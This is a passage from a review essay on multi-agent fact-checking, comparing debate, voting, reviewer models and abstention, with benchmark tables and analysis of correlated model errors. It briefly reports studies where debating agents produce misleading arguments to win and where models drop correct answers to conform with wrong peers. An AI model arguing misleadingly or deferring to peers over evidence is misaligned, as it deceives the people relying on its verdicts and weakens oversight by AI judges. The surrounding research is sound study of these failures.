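Researchers usually score these systems by macro-F1. They calculate the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each verdict, then average the results. If half the claims are true, random guessing scores about 50 out of 100, and giving every claim the same verdict scores about 33.

Trinh and colleagues compared their team with several simpler methods, all using GPT-4o-mini. Self-Ask and FOLK also split up the claim and search the web, but they read only snippets.

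| Test | Model alone | Self-Ask | FOLK | Team of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER, two articles needed | 52.1 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| HOVER, three articles | 44.9 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 61.7 |
| HOVER, four articles | 41.9 | 46.0 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| FEVEROUS, numerical | 46.5 | 55.3 | 48.7 | 54.8 |
| FEVEROUS, several steps | 50.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 60.1 |
| FEVEROUS, text and tables | 59.1 | 54.2 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
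| SciFact-Open, scientific claims | 49.7 | 60.9 | 73.7 | 77.0 |

The paper says the team won six of the seven tests, but the team won five, because Self-Ask did better on the numerical one. The headline improvement of 12.3% also looks overstated, since the team's average over the seven tests is 61.8, which is 6% higher than FOLK's 58.1. Only 100 claims were used from each dataset, so most of the leads could be due to chance. On the hardest HOVER claims, the team did little better than random guessing.

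The team also had better search than the systems it was compared with, because it read full pages and filtered publishers. Trinh and colleagues did not test one agent working alone with the same search tools, so we can't tell from the table whether dividing the roles helped. Another experiment suggests that search mattered a great deal. When the query agent wrote one query per subclaim instead of three, the same four agents' score on scientific claims fell from 77.0 to 46.2, which was lower than the model scored alone with no search.

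The team's performance also depends on the underlying model. With Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, the team scored between 31.5 and 33.3 on five of the seven tests, about what it would get by giving every claim the same verdict.

CARP provides better evidence about the roles themselves, because Lo and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. In CARP, one team of agents argues that the claim is true and another that it is false. Each reads the other's case and may change its mind, and then a neutral moderator decides. The tests used 4,000 claims from HOVER and 2,962 from FEVEROUS, with Wikipedia as the source. The table shows how the macro-F1 score of one version, which combined the small open models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, changed with each modification:

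| | HOVER, two articles | HOVER, three | HOVER, four | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 74.6 | 65.5 | 62.8 | 71.3 |
| Without opposing teams | −2.2 | −1.5 | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| Without clearer subclaims | −2.7 | −3.0 | −5.2 | −5.0 |
| With the right evidence supplied | +2.2 | +7.7 | +7.8 | +22.0 |

The opposing teams added about two or three points when the evidence and the plan for checking it stayed the same. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the benefit of having several agents argue, though even the reduced system had separate agents for splitting and planning. Supplying the right evidence helped far more on most tests. Lo and colleagues ran each test only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

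CARP's lead over earlier teams is also small. Its best version beat the strongest of them by 0.5 to 2.4 points, and part of that lead may come from better models. It used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while its two closest rivals, PACAR and LoCal, used the older GPT-3.5. Adding Claude to a version that used only GPT-4o raised the scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points when the system could search. When it couldn't search, adding Claude lowered the scores, because the moderator tended to reject claims when the models disagreed.

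For a claim that required three articles, the two-model version made about 46 model calls, compared with 29 for a one-model version, and took at least two minutes. At that rate, checking a 30-claim answer one claim at a time would take an hour or more.

TRUST Agents shows that an elaborate system can perform badly when its evidence is poor. Gaddam and colleagues tested it on LIAR, a collection of short American political statements, with a limited library of Wikipedia pages, news and government documents. The simpler version answered "uncertain" about 70% of the time, and the version with a jury did so about 82% of the time. The jury version's accuracy was 52.0% if "uncertain" counted as true and 49.5% if it counted as false. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model working alone and without search, scored 58.0%. BERT, a much older kind of language model, scored 65.2% after training on LIAR's labels.

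The jury version's frequent abstentions are harder to defend because its definite verdicts were unreliable. It answered "uncertain" on 82% of claims and gave a definite verdict on the other 18%. The sum of its two accuracy figures counts each correct verdict twice and each "uncertain" once, so correct verdicts make up about $(52.0 + 49.5 - 82)/2$, or 10%, of all claims. That is only a little more than half of the definite verdicts. Gaddam and colleagues name retrieval as the main bottleneck, but they did not test a single agent with the same library.

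Adding roles can make a team less accurate. Fenza and colleagues began with four agents, one each to check facts, historical and political context, media bias, and public sentiment. On 13,332 claims from FEVER, a dataset based on Wikipedia, the system was 78.0% accurate. Removing the public sentiment agent raised accuracy to 78.7%, and removing the media bias agent as well raised it to 85.3%. These figures exclude claims on which the system reached no verdict, whose share fell from 10.7% with four agents to 1.8% with two. If those claims counted as errors, accuracy would have risen from about 70% to 84%.

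The two agents that Fenza and colleagues removed had little to contribute, since public opinion is poor evidence of whether a sentence agrees with Wikipedia. Agents with more relevant roles can help. *RW-Post* (2025) reports that removing the agent that plans the search from AgentFact, a team that checks social media posts with images, lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 52.7%. But a single agent could also plan its search before starting. Fenza and colleagues compared their teams only with older models that had no search, so their results don't show whether even two agents were better than one.

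### Products with a second model

Microsoft already sells a product that works much as Kautz predicted. Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes reports from workplace and web sources, has a review step called Critique. GPT drafts the report, and Claude reviews it before the user sees it. Microsoft says the review makes the report better structured and more complete, favours reputable sources and ensures that key statements have clear citations. Critique runs by default for organisations that allow Anthropic's models.

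*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on Microsoft's blog (gauravanand, 2026), reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks in ten fields. Perplexity Deep Research was the best system in the benchmark's original paper. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the lead is probably not due to chance. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* presents the result as a significant advantage over single-model approaches.

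The two products differ in their models, search systems and instructions, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the reviewer contributed. Measuring that would require running Researcher with and without Critique on the same tasks. DRACO's total score also combines accuracy with completeness and objectivity, so a reviewer could raise it just by filling gaps in the draft, without removing any false statements.

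Model Council, Researcher's other feature of this kind, sends the same question to research agents based on GPT and Claude so that the user can compare their reports. Microsoft offers it only through Frontier, its programme for experimental features. If the reports disagree, the user has a reason to check the sources. Agreement is harder to interpret because both models may have made the same mistake.

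## Debate and voting among models

In multi-agent debate, several models check one another by answering the same question, reading each other's answers and revising their own. The simplest alternative is a majority vote, in which the models never see each other's answers and the software picks the most common one. If debating helps, it should score higher than a vote.

### How a debate works

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the standard procedure:

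1. Several agents, usually copies of one model, answer the question independently.
2. The software pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. It repeats the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. It takes the most common final answer, or a judge model chooses one.

In one example of debate, ChatGPT and Google's Bard calculated how long Carla would take to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes, and Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT redid its own and got 160, which is correct. A vote on the first answers could not have produced 160, because neither model had proposed it.

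For most experiments, Du and colleagues used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds. Two of their tests concerned facts. One asked for biographies of computer scientists, and the other used 100 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. These are the scores, in per cent:

| | One answer | One agent reviewing its own answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | 73.8 |
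| MMLU | 63.9 | 57.7 | 71.1 |

The MMLU scores have margins of almost five points either way, so the gain could be due to chance. The gain on biographies is less likely to be due to chance, but the score measures only part of their accuracy. ChatGPT compared each biography with a list of facts from Wikipedia, and the researchers ignored any fact that it marked "uncertain". An invented claim about something not on the list therefore did not lower the score. Leaving out a doubtful fact could also raise the score, and Du and colleagues report that agents tended to drop facts on which they disagreed.

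"Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate" does not compare debate with a vote in its factual tests, on the grounds that the answers are too hard to compare. That is true of biographies, but MMLU is multiple choice, so its answers are easy to count. In the paper's mathematics tests, debate beat a vote by 81.8% to 69.0% on arithmetic and 85.0% to 81.0% on school word problems. But the vote used three answers per question, while three agents debating for two rounds write at least six.

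### What a vote can do

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of $N$ models independently has a probability $p$ of choosing the right one. If $N$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k > N/2} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k} .$$

With five models and $p$ at 60%, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. Voting favors whichever answer the models are most likely to give, so if $p$ is 40%, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time. With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more votes than any other.

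Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two methods using five agents. They ran three forms of debate, each for two, three and five rounds, on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, word problems, medicine, logic, common sense and people's preferences between chatbot replies. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent:

| Model | One agent | Best of the nine debates | Vote of five |
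|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

The vote also used fewer answers per question, five compared with 15 for even a two-round debate. With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods performed about equally on four benchmarks.

Voting's higher average with Qwen comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote got 99% and the best debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, that debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. On the medical questions, which are probably the closest to factual recall, the best debate beat the vote by about two points with Qwen and lost by about two points with Llama. Two points is only five or six of the 272 questions.

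### Why debate may add nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight. Let $a$ be its weight on the right answer and $s$ the total of all its weights, so that its belief in the right answer, and its chance of giving it, is $p = a/s$. The agent then reads $N$ answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If $c$ of them are right, its new belief is

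$$p' = \frac{a + c}{s + N} .$$

If all the agents started with the same weights, the expected number of right answers is $Np$. The expected new belief is therefore

$$\frac{a + Np}{s + N} = \frac{sp + Np}{s + N} = p .$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game, since the gambler may win or lose each round but the expected gain from each round is zero.

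Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so their belief is 60%. After one exchange, these are the possible results:

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 46.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 73.3% |

The average new belief is still 60%, but the exchange lowers the accuracy of a vote from 68.3% to 67.5%. This happens here because all five agents have seen the same sample of answers, so an unlucky sample misleads them all.

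The result depends on strong assumptions. The agents must start with the same beliefs and all see every answer, although Choi and colleagues show that the result also holds for some other arrangements, such as agents that see only their own answers. More importantly, the agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. In the download example, ChatGPT reread the problem and found an answer no agent had given, which the theoretical model doesn't allow. If good reasoning persuades agents more often than bad reasoning does, their belief in the right answer should rise.

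Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by measuring individual agents' average accuracy in each round. It was nearly flat on most benchmarks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds. The measurements also seem to begin after the first exchange. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the arithmetic right, but the first measured average was 54%, so the largest change may have happened before that measurement. The martingale looks like a fair approximation of how models behave in later rounds, though not an exact description.

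When the software let any agent that gave the right answer keep it, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. This can't be used in practice because the software has to know the right answer. Nudging agents towards the majority answer raised the average to about 76%, still just below the plain vote.

### Comparisons at equal cost

A debate uses several times as much computation as a single answer, so a fair test gives the alternative the same budget. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, did this with 23 open models, most of them small. Three agents debating over three rounds write nine answers, so they compared each debate with nine independent answers from the same model. Average scores were, in per cent:

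| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

The first three rows use a majority vote. For biographies, the researchers pooled the nine texts and measured the share of checkable claims that a reference article supported. Debate beat a single answer but never clearly beat nine independent ones. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the agents reread each other's answers.

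During the debates, agents changed wrong answers to right ones in 7.6% of cases and right answers to wrong ones in 4.0%. Almost all of the benefit came from the first exchange. But voting over more answers improved accuracy at least as much as debate did.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, using about six model calls per question. No method beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.7% with Du and colleagues' debate method, 80.7% with one step-by-step answer and 82.1% with a vote over several such answers. Part of the gap arose because the debating agents had not been told to reason step by step, and adding that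 instruction improved their scores.

Debate also depends heavily on its settings. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) compared debate with other methods on seven datasets using GPT-3.5 and found that it did not reliably do better. When they told agents to agree with each other 90% of the time, a method in which one agent plays devil's advocate went from worst to best on a medical exam. But they had chosen the 90% setting using questions from the same exam, so the result probably overstates the gain on new questions. On a set of trick arithmetic problems, more disagreement worked better.

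Measurement errors can favour either debate or voting. When Choi and colleagues used an older program to extract the final answers to word problems, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the models to mark their final answers clearly, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Ferreira and colleagues found an error that put debate at a disadvantage. Some debates grew so long that the models had no room left to reply, and the software counted the empty replies as wrong. Fixing this reduced voting's lead in one comparison from 1.8 points to almost nothing.

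*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) let agents revise their answers without seeing anyone else's. On hard MMLU questions, this matched or beat debate for all three models tested, so some of the benefit of debate may come from reconsidering an answer. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), seven agents and a judge scored 92.4% on MMLU, compared with 90.8% for one agent. On StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, the group scored 75.0% and the single agent 77.0%. The group used about five or six times as many tokens as the single agent.

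The evidence covers a narrow range of designs, though. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that most use the same basic arrangement out of convention, not because anyone had compared it with the alternatives. Most equal-compute tests also use small or old models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models deliberately, because debate can't do much to improve a model that already gets nearly everything right.

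### When debate does better

A vote fails when some agents have the right answer but more of them share a wrong one. *When Debate Helps* (2026) argues that debate can correct the result if at least one agent proposes the right answer and the final step selects answers for being correct, not for being common. Mathematics often meets the second condition because agents can check each step of one another's working. This is harder with a fact such as an obscure date of birth, where the only evidence available may be another model's memory.

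*Think More or Read More?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. With a fixed number of tokens, voting does at least as well as debate unless reading other agents' answers raises the limit of what a model can solve.

Mixing different models is one way to get agents to propose more right answers. When Zhang and colleagues let each agent pick at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, Du and colleagues' debate method averaged 76.7%, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o-mini alone and 69.9% for Llama alone. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the mixed debate with a vote, but their figures allow a rough comparison on the seven benchmarks where they could use voting. On these, the mixed debate averaged 80.0%, and a vote over answers from GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 80.4%.

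Ferreira and colleagues made the missing comparison between debate and voting, using 80 teams of three different models. A vote over nine answers from the same three models beat debate by about one point. In debate, mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of copies of one model, so variety did help the agents correct each other, though not enough to match the vote. The clearest exception was a set of larger teams, with four models and five agents, in which debate beat the equivalent vote by 2.8 points on MMLU.

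Debate has a clearer advantage when the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that debate beat direct questioning on reading tasks where only the debaters could see the source article, but that results on other tasks were mixed. In one version, the debaters can use only quotations that software has matched against the text. The judge then learns something from the debate that voting could not have provided. Such a debate is closer to Kautz's idea of agents keeping each other honest than one among copies with the same memory.

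A separate judge is not enough on its own to correct errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave AI judges a belief about each claim before they heard the arguments. The debate raised the judges' accuracy by 4.0 to 7.9 points when that belief was right and lowered it by 1.7 to 12.6 points when it was wrong. Hearing both sides reinforced the judges' initial beliefs in both cases.

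How well debate works also depends on the agents' incentives. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents assigned to opposite sides produce misleading arguments in order to win, while agents told to reach consensus drop useful objections. The paper's alternative, which asks agents to cooperate by supplying informative and truthful messages, detected errors better than earlier forms of debate. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also found that collaborative debate did better than adversarial debate.

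### Long answers and individual claims

Voting works well when answers are short enough to match. If three of five models answer "Lima", software can count the votes. But five biographies of the same person will all be different, and the best answer may combine facts from several of them. Choosing the most typical biography would keep its mistakes.

One solution is to split long answers into atomic claims and vote on each one, but a model that leaves out a claim doesn't necessarily disagree with it. If only two of five biographies mention a prize, the other three models may reject the claim or may just have left it out. The software has to ask each model about the prize directly, and doing this for every claim turns one long question into many short ones.

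Debate over claims works on the same principle but adds arguments. In *ART* (2026), one agent supports a claim, another attacks it and a judge compares their arguments in a structured tournament. *Program-Guided Refinement with Debate* (Xue, Liu and colleagues) applies debate at an earlier stage. One agent splits a claim into a series of checks, two others look for errors in that plan, and a fourth rewrites it. This could catch problems like the one with the claim about the sumo wrestler Toyozakura, where splitting the claim left out the reason his career ended.

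Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, provide the best test of whether arguing over a claim beats voting on it. They gave every method the same evidence for 300 real claims, so no method could gain from a better search. In their version of debate, called a Tribunal, an Advocate and a Challenger each put forward findings with quotations. Software checks each quotation against the passage it cites, and an Auditor then judges the quotation without knowing which side offered it. Finally, software works out the verdict from the findings that survive, or abstains if none do. The alternatives were one judge reading the evidence once and the same judge reading it five times, with the passages in a different order each time. All three used the same small model:

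| Method | Right out of 300 | Definite verdicts | Share of definite verdicts that were right | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| Tribunal | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |

For about the same cost, the vote got 32 more claims right. The Tribunal's definite verdicts were not meaningfully more reliable, and it gave far fewer of them. It abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge had gotten right. The sample also put the Tribunal at a disadvantage, because the correct verdict for 45 claims was "conflicting evidence", which its rules almost never allowed.

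The Tribunal was more useful as a second opinion. Using its verdict when it was definite, and the single judge's otherwise, got 195 claims right, almost the same number as the vote. A larger judge, with three times as many weights, got only 156 right, mainly because it more often answered that there was not enough information.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of one model debate whether evidence supported a claim. Across six benchmarks, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single agent's to 4.4 points below it. Two of the gains and one of the losses were statistically reliable. Ji suggests that reliable improvement may require different models, different evidence, or better rules for combining verdicts and abstaining, rather than more rounds of debate.

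### Disagreement as a reason to abstain

A vote produces more than a winning answer. Its margin also indicates how far to trust that answer. In the earlier example, five independent models each had a 60% chance of choosing the right one of two answers. The system can abstain unless enough of them agree:

| Votes needed to answer | Questions answered | Right when answering | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
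|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 68% | 32 |
| 4 of 5 | 42% | 79% | 9 |
| 5 of 5 | 9% | 88% | 1 |

Requiring all five models to agree nearly eliminates false answers, but the system then declines to answer nine questions in ten. The trade-off is less severe with real questions, because they vary in difficulty and models agree on most of the easy ones. The calculation also assumes that the models make their mistakes independently, and copies of one model often don't.

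Counting disagreements requires software that can tell when two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample several answers to a question and group those that imply one another. If a share $p_g$ of the answers falls in group $g$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g .$$

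DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday were all different, so their entropy is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If the model had answered "1 January" twice and "New Year's Day" once, the entropy would be zero, since all three answers mean the same date. High entropy is a reason to abstain. For a long answer, such as a biography, the method turns each claim into questions and samples new answers to them, which avoids comparing whole biographies.

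Even if entropy were zero in the second case, 1 January could still be the wrong date. Low entropy shows only that a model answers consistently, and some models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra in the tests by Kelly and colleagues, nearly always repeat their mistakes.

Another approach is to test how easily a model can be persuaded to change its answer. Du and colleagues noticed that when copies of a model all gave the same answer, it was very difficult to persuade one of them to change it, but when the copies disagreed on a fact, they changed their answers quickly. They suggested using ease of persuasion to measure confidence, which might work better than asking the model, since it reported high confidence in all its answers. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses similar ideas to decide when a system should abstain. In one version, other models comment on an answer before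 a judge decides whether to give it. In another, they challenge the answer with conflicting information, and the system abstains if the first model changes its answer.

It is unclear whether the challengers should be different models. Pavlíček and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on abstention, note that weaker models gained more from other models' comments than from those of a copy of themselves playing a different role, while the strongest model tested gained more from its own copy's comments.

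Kalai and colleagues found that even the simplest version can work, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. The method is less reliable when the evidence is missing. Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant passages for each claim and left only passages written for other claims. Their judges and Tribunals still gave definite verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have been right, because a model can remember a fact without being shown it, but the evidence supplied would rarely have justified them.

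A system that uses disagreement in this way should measure it before the debate begins. Du and colleagues found that their agents usually ended in agreement, sometimes on a wrong answer, which they then confidently said was correct. A user who saw only the final answers could not tell that the agents had disagreed.

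## Why several models can agree on the same falsehood

Voting helps only if the voters make different mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet described the ideal case in his jury theorem of 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each member has the same chance, above 50%, of being right. If the members err independently, the chance of a wrong majority falls towards zero as the group grows.

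Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time. The majority is wrong when two or all three of them are wrong, which happens with probability

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104 .$$

Now suppose the agents are just as accurate, but half of each agent's errors fall on the same 10% of questions, where they all give the same wrong answer. The majority is wrong on every one of those questions. Each agent's other errors fall at random on the remaining 90%, so it gets one in nine of them wrong. The majority's error rate is then

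$$0.1 + 0.9 \left[ 3 \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2 \tfrac{8}{9} + \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \right] = 0.131 .$$

Adding agents shrinks the term in brackets but leaves the 0.1 untouched:

| Agents | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 10.0% |

Shared errors also make agreement less informative. When errors are independent, the three agents all agree on 52% of the questions, and only 1.5% of those unanimous answers are wrong. When half the errors are shared, the team looks more reliable because its agents all agree on 73% of the questions, but 13.8% of those unanimous answers are wrong.

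### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, and pairs picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, and pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice.

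These figures don't prove that the models share misconceptions. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will seem to share a mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for answer-key errors with 15 small models and a set of rough estimation questions. About 5.5% of the questions had a suspect answer key, but removing them made little difference. The models still erred in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 between two models' errors.

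Raw agreement is also misleading because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} ,$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Two independent models that are 90% accurate on four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.46. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

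Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, which suggests that this trend does not arise simply because good models fail only on the hardest questions.

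Kim and colleagues found the same trend and compared it with other causes. On Hugging Face, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, other things being equal, and 7.6 points more often if they had the same architecture. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

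Shared training data is the most obvious explanation for the similarity between different companies' models. If a false date appears on many websites, every developer that collects those websites will train on it. This explanation is hard to test because most developers don't publish their data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers it as an intuition, along with similar architectures, similar training methods and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output.

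### Measurements on newer models

Tests from 2026 include much stronger models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model in a group fails on the same question. If they all fail on a share $\beta$ of questions, no method that picks one of the models' answers can be more than $1-\beta$ accurate.

In a group of 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of easier benchmarks. The worked example above has a realistic pairwise correlation of 0.44. But all 15 models failed together on only 3.3% of the questions, compared with 10% in the example. Chen proves that the correlation between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails, so anyone building a team has to measure joint failures directly.

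Multiple-choice tests can hide shared ignorance, because in a large group some model will probably pick the right option by luck. On each of 79 graduate-level science questions from a benchmark called GPQA, at least one model picked the right option. When Chen asked the same questions without the options, which is how people usually ask a chatbot questions, every model failed on the same ten (12.7%).

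A group of models can also fail when some of its members answer correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

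Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent voters. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 votes, and no number of further models with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9% of those verdicts were wrong. "Wrong" here means different from the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of these errors may be matters of interpretation.

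Unanimous answers to factual questions can often be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers agreed on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On the much harder MedXpertQA, they agreed on 29%, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

Mathematics is an exception. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that whole panels almost never agreed on the same wrong answer to a competition problem, though they did on 3% of the science questions in GPQA. On one competition, accuracy rose from 41% with two models to 73% with six. A slip in a calculation can produce almost any number, so wrong answers tend to differ, while a common misconception tends to produce the same answer each time. Questions of fact are probably more like the science questions.

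### Agents that give up right answers

The errors described so far arise before the agents communicate. Communication can add more, because an agent that was right may adopt another's mistake.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared the accuracy of each team's vote before and after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy for all ten teams on common-sense questions, seven on MMLU, and four on school word problems. The worst case was a team of one Llama and two Mistrals, the weaker model. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 40% to 28%, while Llama alone scored 56%.

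Across all the debates, agents changed answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Telling them they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not help. But the team with one of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU.

A live debate mixes peer pressure with genuine argument. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, isolated the pressure by inventing the peers. They asked 23 open models a question, then asked it again along with wrong answers attributed to up to four other models. The table shows how often a model dropped a right answer for the peers' wrong one, in per cent:

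| What the peers said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Wrong majority, one peer right | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| All four wrong | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| All four wrong, with great certainty | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| All four wrong, with a brief reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

For comparison, people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment agreed with a unanimous wrong group on about 32% of trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), though Asch's tasks were different. The models were less likely to follow peers who expressed certainty than peers who just stated an answer.

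The effect was strongest on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, and there it was stronger for numbers and dates than for people's names. A model can recheck a calculation, but it has little to check a date against except its own memory. Deferring to four peers would often be sensible if they had reached their answers independently. But if all four were trained on the same text, their agreement may be little more evidence than a single agent's answer.

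The results may not carry over to the strongest models. The 23 models had between 14 and 70 billion weights, and the researchers turned off any thinking mode for the tests in the table.

Making agents more stubborn also makes them harder to correct. Hussain and Nielbo also showed models right answers from their peers after the models had answered wrongly. Across all five instructions that demanded an immediate answer, models that kept more of their right answers accepted fewer corrections. The best published method, which asks the model to reflect, saved 7.9 points of right answers on MMLU but lost 15.3 points of corrections. Reasoning step by step improved both, but only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer themselves, and not on SimpleQA.

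Wrong peers may also have more influence than right ones. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small models the answers of six invented peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when the peers all agreed on a wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were divided and 51.5% when the peers all agreed on the right one. The second increase is probably smaller partly because the questions a model first got wrong tend to be harder. The models also varied widely. When all the peers were wrong, Qwen abandoned 95.5% of its right answers and Gemma 18.4%.

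### Judges that accept their own mistakes

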